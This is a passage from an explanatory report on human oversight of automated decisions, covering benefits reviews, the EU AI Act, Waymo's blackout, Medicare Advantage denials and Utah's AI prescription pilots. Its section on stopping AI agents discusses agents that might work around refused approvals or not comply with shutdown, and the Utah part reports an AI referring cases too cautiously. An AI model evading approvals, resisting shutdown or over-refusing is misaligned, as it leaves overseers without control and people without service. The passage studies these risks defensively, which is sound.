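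The agency should also review a random sample of confident stops. A 5% sample of the other 18,000 would contain 900 stops, including about 20 of the 400 wrongful ones. Reviewing them would protect very few claimants, but the agency could estimate roughly how common confident errors are.

Deferring more cases can make a system look more accurate without improving its judgement. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested several ways of assessing 216 artificial answers to job interview questions. One method decided 200 of them and disagreed with the reference decision in 4.5% of those cases. A stricter version decided 184 and disagreed in 3.8%. One of its extra checks deferred an answer unless the system gave the same recommendation for three differently worded versions of it. That check held back 11 more decisions, ten of which had matched the reference. The references came partly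 from AI, so the experiment can't show how well any of the methods would work in real recruitment, but it does show why a deployer should report both the error rate and the share of cases its system decides.

### Whether the decision waits

If an automated system stops a benefit payment immediately and a reviewer looks at the decision later, the claimant may miss her rent before anyone opens her file. It is usually better to continue the payment until the reviewer has decided. Some decisions, such as whether a car should brake, can't wait for a reviewer, and others, such as whether a bank should block a suspicious transfer, can wait only minutes.

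Waiting also does some harm, because 19,000 of the agency's 20,000 stops are correct. If a wrongful continuation normally lasts a year and its harm builds up evenly, each week's delay adds about 365 units of harm across the year's stops. Review by these staff reduces harm by 3,810 units, so an average wait of more than about ten weeks would cancel its benefit.

The agency also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews a case. If every unreviewed stop took effect, the 1,000 wrongful ones would cause 10,000 units of harm. If every unreviewed stop lapsed, 19,000 people would wrongly keep their payments, causing 19,000 units. Neither is a good permanent default. The agency could instead continue each payment for two weeks and then pass the case to a senior official, who would have to explicitly approve or reject the stop.

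### What reviewers need

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues:

- reviewers have a way to intervene and override the system;
- they have the information they need to understand and evaluate its decisions;
- they are free to override it when that is appropriate;
- they have "fitting intentions", such as wanting the decisions to be fair.

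The EDPS presents these four conditions as necessary, so a deployer that meets them all still has to test whether its reviewers catch errors. The paper offers practical advice rather than a legal interpretation.

People who are allowed to override a system may still not be free to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which affected how much help they received. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. The benefits agency should let a reviewer continue a payment on her own authority, because requiring a supervisor's signature only when she disagrees with the system would give her a reason to agree with it.

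Reviewers' intentions also depend on their employer. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put the company's interests first. Choosing conscientious reviewers may achieve little if the agency praises them for saving money.

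More information does not always help reviewers. The EDPS recommends a confidence score and a clear rationale, but it also describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with recommendations from software. When a recommendation was wrong, a simple explanation made their choices less accurate. The agency could instead show the reviewer the original payslip beside the income figure the system took from it, so she can check the figure herself.

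Reviewers may also need help deciding where to look. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many checked the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn the AI's weaknesses and concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted clear responsibilities and contact with other reviewers. The workshops were small and didn't test whether the interfaces participants designed would help reviewers catch more errors, so they are more useful for ideas than as proof. The agency could start by telling reviewers which cases its own tests found difficult, such as those with irregular earnings.

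### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems or put their name on them, to make effective human oversight possible. "High-risk" has the Act's technical meaning here, which covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

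- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article does not generally require a person to review each decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate.

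In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the clause on automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The clause defines the bias as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and does not mention the opposite tendency to reject good advice. One of their two main criticisms is that it requires only that people can remain aware of the bias, not that the provider or deployer reduce it. Awareness alone is probably weak protection, since the doctors in Pakistan who accepted planted errors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically.

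Second, the duty falls on the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it does not control how many cases a reviewer must finish. Another article of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, but does not specify how well they must resist the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that enforcement would also be difficult, because nobody can easily prove that someone relied on a system too much when the right answer is unknown. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

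Regulators could use a checklist to assess compliance, asking, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether staff have had training. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that an organisation could pass such a check even if its oversight didn't work. The alternative is to test whether overseers notice and correct errors, which takes expertise and money and may need repeating when the software or staff change. They suggest combining the two, for example by requiring a test when the checklist gives an unclear answer. For a system that can stop someone's income, the test seems worth the expense even if the organisation meets every item on the checklist.

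Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes employment and credit assessment. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until Article 14 applies, deployers in the EU can use it as a design guide, but they must already comply with the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions.

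### How many reviewers the agency needs

Reviewing 20,000 stops a year at 15 minutes each takes 5,000 hours. If each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for casework after leave, training and meetings, the agency needs about 3.3 reviewers.

Four reviewers would have 6,000 hours, which leaves 1,000 to spare. But cases may not arrive evenly. Suppose an annual comparison with tax records produces 2,000 extra stops in one week. Reviewing them would take 500 hours, and four reviewers using only their spare time would need six months to clear the backlog. If a manager told them to finish everything that week, they would have less than three minutes for each case, and the review could easily become a formality.

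The agency controls when it compares the records, so the simplest solution is to spread the work over several months. Software faults and recessions can still lengthen the queue at unpredictable times, so the agency should also train caseworkers from other teams to help when it grows. It should also set a limit on the queue, beyond which the system proposes no new stops until the reviewers catch up.

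### Checking the reviewers

An override rate is the share of a system's decisions that reviewers change. Managers can calculate it easily, but it does not show whether reviewers changed the right decisions. Errors make up 5% of the agency's stops, so a perfect reviewer would override that 5% and correct all 1,000 errors. A reviewer who overrode 5% of stops at random would have the same override rate but correct only about 50 errors and reverse about 950 correct decisions.

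For the same reason, it is hard to interpret an external audit of VioGén, a system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, the audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to VioGén too readily, or it may usually have been right. A target for overrides would make the figure even less useful, because reviewers could meet the target by changing decisions they had no reason to doubt.

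Organisations' own accounts of their checks are even weaker evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites UK government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures don't measure how many errors the checks found.

Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. Airports use a version called threat image projection, which adds fictional weapons and other threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times. The screener learns immediately whether she spotted the item, which also keeps her alert and helps her improve. The benefits agency could plant 200 wrongful stops a year among the 20,000 real cases. This would raise the share of reviewed cases that are wrongful stops only slightly, from 5% to about 6%. With four reviewers, each would see 50 planted cases. If one of them caught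 20, her estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Planted errors can't show how often reviewers reverse correct decisions, and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Blind second decisions help with both problems. Using the same method that measured its caseworkers' error rate, the agency can have a second person decide a random sample of cases afresh and a senior official settle any disagreements. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement, in which two people assess a case in parallel, and notes that it reduces the influence of the first judgement on the second.

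The benefits agency would have to keep the second decision blind. If reviewers receive only stops, the second person knows what the system proposed. The agency could mix 1,000 stops with 1,000 continuations, which would also help it find wrongful continuations. At 15 minutes each, these 2,000 cases and the 200 planted errors would take 550 hours a year and raise the number of reviewers needed from 3.3 to 3.7. Two people can still make the same mistake if the file is missing a document, so the agency should sometimes check the facts with the claimant or her employer.

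### When everyone needs help at once

When a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent remote staff more requests for help than they could answer promptly. The taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that delays from the backlog of requests added to congestion.

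Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's transport regulator. The first lights failed around noon but caused the cars little trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. Not all of these were at dark signals, and in over 96% the car eventually drove on by itself.

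SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though that is probably a count of stops, not cars. It also reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up one ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews dealing with two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give city supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars. *Advice, not control* (2026), a post it had published in February, puts the number of assistants on duty worldwide at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds, an assistant could keep up as long as each car asked no more than about once every 21 minutes. In a blackout, a car might reach a dark signal every few minutes. The real numbers that evening may have been different, and not every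 car is on the road at once, but any team staffed for an average day could face the same problem.

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the robotaxi disruption an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waiting for a remote assistant's answer is a sensible default for one uncertain car, but many cars waiting together can block a street. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. Remote assistants who treat each request separately may not see which cars those are.

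The assistants also have less power than an override would give them. They don't monitor the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice. Suspending the service that evening was a more effective override than any answer to a single car, but the decision came almost an hour after requests surged.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should reduce the backlog, but the cars will cross more dark junctions without confirmation, so Waymo needs good evidence that they can do so safely. The benefits agency could use a similar alert to pause all benefit stoppages if referrals suddenly doubled, which would protect claimants while staff looked for a common cause.

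### Stopping an AI agent

A single AI agent can also overwhelm the person supervising it. Many agents ask permission before they act, and a person who sees too many requests may start approving them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks 200 times a day and a proper check takes a minute. The supervisor would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes a day on checks, nearly all of which would end in approval. If she skipped them, she would save that time and probably see no harm for weeks.

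Deferral by consequence can reduce the number of requests:

| What the agent wants to do | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Read ordinary project files | Allow |
| Edit a draft | Allow, and keep the earlier version |
| Send a message outside the organisation, pay someone or delete records | Wait for approval |
| Change its own permissions or switch off its activity log | Block |

These rules can fail when steps that are harmless on their own cause harm together. An agent might read a confidential file and later include part of it in a routine email. The approval request should therefore show the full message and where its contents came from. Approving a whole plan at the start saves time, but the agent should ask again if it changes the plan.

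The supervisor also needs to be able to stop the agent partway through a task. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing concern in the industry about keeping control of future AI. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the code would require models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement also matters for approvals, because refusing to approve an action achieves little if the agent then looks for another way to do it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

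A deployer shouldn't rely only on training a model to stop when told, because training might not produce the intended behaviour in every situation. The deployer also needs controls that work even if the model doesn't comply, such as cancelling its passwords, cutting its network access and ending its program. These controls must also work on any other agents the model has started.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. If it takes ten actions a minute and the supervisor needs five minutes to notice a problem, it will have taken 50 actions by then. An abrupt stop can also cause damage. For example, an agent moving claimants' records between databases might be stopped after deleting a record from one but before copying it to the other. It should copy each record and check the copy before deleting the original, so that a person can stop it at any point without losing data.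 The deployer should rehearse stopping the agent on realistic tasks, measure how long it takes, and require someone to check the agent's unfinished work before restarting it.

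## Letting affected people contest the decision

A deployer might automate every decision and let people appeal against those they think are wrong, instead of having staff review decisions before they take effect. Staff would then review only the cases where somebody objects.

Suppose the benefits agency does this and wrongly stops payments to 1,000 people, 10% of whom appeal. If 80% of them win, the agency corrects 80 errors and 920 stand. Reviewers who caught 40% of wrongful stops would have corrected 400. At the same 80% success rate, half of the 1,000 people would have to appeal to correct as many.

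Appeals can still be an efficient way to correct errors. If 20 people whose payments the system rightly stopped also appeal, and each of the 120 appeals takes five hours, the agency spends 7.5 hours on each error it corrects, compared with 12.5 hours when reviewers check every stop. But hiring more appeal staff won't correct more errors if nobody else appeals. A claimant may be too ill to appeal, may not understand the letter, or may assume that the computer must be right.

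The agency could also use both review and appeals. If reviewers corrected 400 wrongful stops and a tenth of the other 600 people appealed, 48 more would get their payments back.

### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts have long had to decide when a hearing after the event is enough. In 1972 officials stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits, and he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed three factors:

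- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of more procedure;
- the public interest, including the money and staff time that more procedure would take.

Eldridge lost. The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, that the decision rested mostly on medical records, and that he would receive full back pay if he won later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. A dissenting justice pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after his payments stopped, which back pay would not undo.

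The ruling supports relying on appeals alone less than it may seem to. Before officials stopped Eldridge's payments, they had considered his case, told him their provisional conclusion and reasons, and let him reply in writing. A claimant who first learns of a fully automated decision when her payment fails to arrive has had none of these safeguards.

The three factors seem to favour review at the benefits agency. Its claimants may need the payment for rent or food, so they are closer to the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. If only a tenth of those wronged appeal, review corrects five times as many errors as appeals do, and it needs only about four staff.

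In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Keats Citron argues that this kind of balancing suits automated systems badly. Finding out how a system reaches its decisions has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over many cases. Suppose it would cost £50,000 to find out why the agency's system misreads one type of payslip, and each misreading costs a claimant £2,000. The investigation seems too expensive if a court considers only one claimant, but if the fault affects 100 people a year, the investigation would prevent £200,000 of losses in the first year.

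Citron also warns that programmers inevitably change rules when they turn them into code, in ways that courts and the public can't see. A claimant could prove every fact about her income and still lose because the software applies a rule that no legislature passed. Hearings may not help if the officer presumes the computer is infallible. Citron's proposed remedies include audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each decision, and a requirement that hearing officers explain any reliance on the computer's result.

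### What a usable right needs

People can't contest a decision they don't know about. The agency should write to the claimant before her payment stops, in a language she can read, and tell her that software made the decision and how to challenge it.

She also needs reasons, and the EU's highest court has considered how detailed they must be. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes the case. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to provide it.

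In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled (case C-203/22) that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to reach an automated decision, so that the person affected can understand which of their personal data it used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret can't just withhold the information. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), it must inform an authority or court, which will balance the two sides' interests.

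The benefits agency could meet this standard by telling the claimant that the system read her March payslip as £2,100, and would have continued her payment if the figure had been below £1,400. If she actually earned £1,200, she could spot the mistake immediately. An explanation would help her much less if the system had inferred hidden income from dozens of spending patterns, because she might find nothing to correct. The ruling concerns information that people request, but the agency should put the reasons in its first letter, because many claimants won't know to ask.

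The appeal deadline must leave claimants time to get advice and documents. A month can be too short if the letter takes a week to arrive and an employer takes three weeks to replace a lost payslip. The agency should count from the day the claimant receives the letter and accept late appeals when the claimant has a good reason.

Whoever hears the appeal must have the power to reverse the decision and look at the evidence afresh, because running the same software again would probably produce the same mistake. The agency should not be allowed to stop the payment again on the same evidence. When an appeal reveals a fault, the agency should also search for other people affected by it. If one claimant proves that the system misread her payslip, the agency can correct the decisions for everyone with that type of payslip, including those who never appealed.

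Finally, the claimant may need her payment to continue until someone decides the appeal. An appeal then works much more like review beforehand, because a wrongful stop does no harm if it never takes effect. Continuing payments could prevent more harm than it causes even if people who should lose their payments appeal just to delay the loss. If all 20,000 people appealed and each appeal took eight weeks, paying the 19,000 whose payments should stop would cause about 2,900 units of harm, while protecting 80% of the 1,000 whose payments should not would prevent 8,000.

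However, 20,000 appeals at five hours each would take 100,000 hours, and reviewing every stop first would take far fewer. The agency could discourage weak appeals by making people who lose repay the money, but that might also deter claimants with good cases.

### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. Many of them choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the cover and may require its approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research organisation, reports how often insurers refused and what happened next. The last three rows below follow from its percentages:

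| Requests for approval, 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Decided | 52.8 million |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Denials appealed | about 470,000 (11.5% of denials) |
| Denials fully or partly reversed | about 380,000 (80.7% of appeals) |
| Denials never appealed | about 3.6 million |

Appeals are not a random sample of denials, so the fact that about 81% of appealed denials were wrong doesn't mean that 81% of all denials were. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if every unappealed denial was right, to about 98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. Patients and doctors probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, so the true rate may well be below 81%, but the appeals data can't show how far below.

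A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. Even then, the patient may have waited longer for care that the insurer eventually approved.

The benefits agency's reversal rate could vary enormously without any change in its system. In each case below, 100 of the 1,000 people wrongly stopped appeal and 80 of them win, while everyone whom the system rightly stopped loses:

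| Appeals by people rightly stopped | Total appeals | Share of appeals that succeed | Share of all stops that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 67% | 5% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 8% | 5% |

The Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, where the two sides' reversal rates ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted.

Appeal rates and success rates differ widely between insurers. Patients appealed 1.6% of denials by Kaiser Foundation Health Plan but 19.9% of those by CVS Health. Appeals succeeded 51.0% of the time at Kaiser and 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022. That lower rate could mean better first decisions or stricter review of appeals. The programme also requires approval for a much narrower set of services. A deployer therefore shouldn't offer a low reversal rate as proof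 that its system is accurate.

KFF's figures don't separate decisions that involved AI from the rest, so they can't show whether software made denials more or less accurate.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict software estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Patients and bereaved families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the insurer used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement and that staff had to keep nursing stays within 1% of the predicted length. It also alleges that UnitedHealth withheld the software's reports as proprietary and that patients who won an appeal soon received another denial.

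Glennette Kell could not walk after leg surgery. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth gave her two days' notice that it would stop paying for her nursing care. She received a second denial on 26 September 2023, the day before she won her appeal of the first. She lost the next appeal and paid about $10,000 herself. If the allegations are true, she couldn't rely on the result of an appeal even when she won.

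The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew the software had a 90% error rate. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that this figure is only the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint's claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal is also weak, because it comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance.

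UnitedHealth denies the central allegations about nH Predict in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). It accepts that it paid for the care of one patient, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, from 1 to 20 July 2022 and did not pay after it denied coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth business, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions.

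No court has yet decided who is right. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota assumed that the allegations were true, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a case. It dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces state rules on the same subject. The other two, both contract claims, survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

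The court also let the patients sue without completing the four levels of appeal. It reasoned that repeated denials, and UnitedHealth's alleged practice of paying the few claims that got far enough, would make it virtually impossible to finish the process. Patients had to pay for care or go without it. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which it had found no irreparable harm and benefits had continued during the appeal.

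A further *Order* (2026), issued by the same court in March, left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the software works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong or that the software caused them.

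The families have waited three years, and Georgetown Law's list of filings through 18 September 2026 shows no ruling on the merits or on whether they can represent other patients. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027, but several later scheduling orders may have changed it.

### California's rule for medical denials

California supplements appeals with limits on how insurers use AI in the original decision. Its law SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that the state regulates. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that the care is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. Insurers can still use AI to help, but the tool must consider the patient's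 own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data.

SB 1120 would probably not help the patients in the nH Predict case. The Minnesota court held that federal law displaced state rules on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle claims, and the same reasoning may apply to SB 1120. Federal rules separately require a physician or other suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity.

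A clinician's licence does not guarantee that she will consider the case. Licensed doctors at Cigna reportedly rejected claims without opening patients' files. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, so patients still need a usable appeal. Whoever hears the appeal should be able to find out which records the clinician opened and how long she spent on them.

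## Removing the reviewer in stages and planning for withdrawal

A deployer can remove human reviewers gradually, using the results of each stage to decide whether to go further. The benefits agency could do this in four stages for its decisions to stop payments:

| Stage | What happens | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system decides each case, but caseworkers don't see its answers and only their decisions take effect | The system would cause less harm than the caseworkers do | None, as the agency simply fixes the system and tests again |
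| Approval | A caseworker must approve each stop before it takes effect | Live results match the silent run, and planted errors show that reviewers would notice if they didn't | A new kind of error appears, or the software changes |
| Review afterwards | Stops take effect, and a caseworker examines each one within days | The error rate holds steady, and staff restore payments before claimants miss their rent | Errors pass a limit set in advance, or corrections come too late |
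| Audit | Staff examine a random sample of stops | None, as audits continue for as long as the system runs | The sample contains more errors than the limit allows |

Silent running puts no claimant at risk, and the system and the reviewer decide each case separately. In the approval stage, automation bias can lead reviewers to accept the system's wrong answers, so a high agreement rate there is weaker evidence of accuracy than the same rate in a silent run.

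The largest step is from having a caseworker approve each stop beforehand to having one review it afterwards. From then on, each stop is a fully automated decision, even if a caseworker reads the file the next morning. The agency should have its explanations, appeals and override working before it takes that step.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has written similar stages into its agreements with health companies. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. The aim is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, Vaidya (2026) reports that three pilots approved in October could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

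A new pilot lets an AI from Nolla Health diagnose acne and issue the first prescription. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

If the physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3% by the rule of three. If they still have found none after 500 patients, the bound falls to 0.6%. Both figures are valid only if physicians notice every error. If they noticed only 40%, finding no errors among 100 patients would be compatible with an error rate of about 7%.

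The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a first stage in which two physicians must independently approve each prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage once physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stops", the rules that block a prescription or send the patient to a physician. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the agreement condition, but the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 11%.

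The second condition is also weaker than it sounds, because few patients may trigger a hard stop. If ten of the first 100 do and the AI catches all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such cases. Nolla could get better evidence by running the system on hundreds of invented patients who should trigger a hard stop.

The office's description differs from Bruce's in two respects. The office asks for this record "across hundreds of cases" before the first move, and it describes the final stage as a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions. A deployer copying this approach should settle such details in the signed agreement.

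### How a short list of treatments lowers the stakes

Nolla's AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

At an error rate of 3%, 1,000 patients would receive about 30 wrong prescriptions. If the usual result is irritated skin and a few wasted weeks, the state might reasonably accept that risk during a trial, but it could not accept 30 wrong prescriptions for isotretinoin. In the earlier formula, the short list reduces P, the loss from permitting an unacceptable system, and so lowers the standard of proof.

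It also makes later review more useful, since a physician who finds a mistake after a few days can usually just tell the patient to stop using the cream. But the list doesn't remove the risk of a wrong diagnosis, and a patient whose rash isn't acne may lose time before getting the right treatment.

### The earlier renewal pilot

Utah's first prescription pilot covers far more medicines. The state signed the agreement for it in October 2025 with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The original list of 192 drugs ranged from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban. A third company, Legion Health, has permission to renew some psychiatric medicines.

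| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each case | First 250 patients (later 250 prescriptions in each medication group) | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Final stage | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement rate required | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

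The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed although it is titled a draft, names benchmarks such as the agreement rate but sets no pass marks for them. The office did set pass marks for Legion.

Doctronic's early results would have failed both of the other pilots' tests. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had judged renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because only disagreements got a second review, which could add agreements but not remove any.

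Disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If physicians checking Legion's requests also agree with each other only 91% of the time, the AI would have to agree with them more often than their colleagues do to pass. A 98% agreement rate might then mean that the physicians were approving its answers without much thought. Utah should measure how often physicians agree when they decide the same cases separately, and set the pass mark with that figure in mind.

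The original first stage was also too short for a list of 192 drugs, because 250 patients averaged only 1.3 per drug. Utah has since required 250 prescriptions in each medication group before that group can advance. If a group had no errors in 250 prescriptions, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1.2%. The state also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine.

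When the AI referred a case to a physician instead of renewing the prescription, the physician thought the AI was too cautious 31% of the time. One of the company's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the new version would approve cases that the old one had referred, so the 91% agreement rate would not cover them. After a change like this, a deployer should return to an earlier stage and start counting again.

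### What the medical critics dispute

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to check for side effects, adjust the dose and make sure the drug still works. Without this review, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

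The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal, and that the later stages would begin only if the AI proved safe. This is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it leaves open what evidence would justify the later ones.

Other physicians share the board's concern. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that medicine also depends on "judgment, context, and accountability". The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

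Doctronic replies that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects and other medicines might be more thorough than current practice. The published results can't show whether it is, because they compare the AI with physicians checking its work, not with ordinary renewals.

Those physicians also used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a recent blood test, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. Such access would help with this problem.

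Every prescription in these pilots carries the name of a licensed physician. Once physicians check only a sample, most will carry the name of a physician who never saw them, so the name won't be evidence of human review. Doctronic was still in its first stage about seven months into the pilot, so its early results can't show how patients fare without prior review.

### Fixing the stopping rules in advance

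Utah can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, but officials may hesitate to use that power against a popular service, and a company can blame one bad month on chance. A stopping rule avoids much of this argument by setting in advance what staff will count and how often, what result requires action, and who must act. In the Nolla pilot, for example, a severe adverse event requires a report within 24 hours and a return to full physician review.

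Rules based on error rates are harder to set, because chance alone will sometimes produce a bad result. If a weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Staff who have seen several false alarms may start to ignore them.

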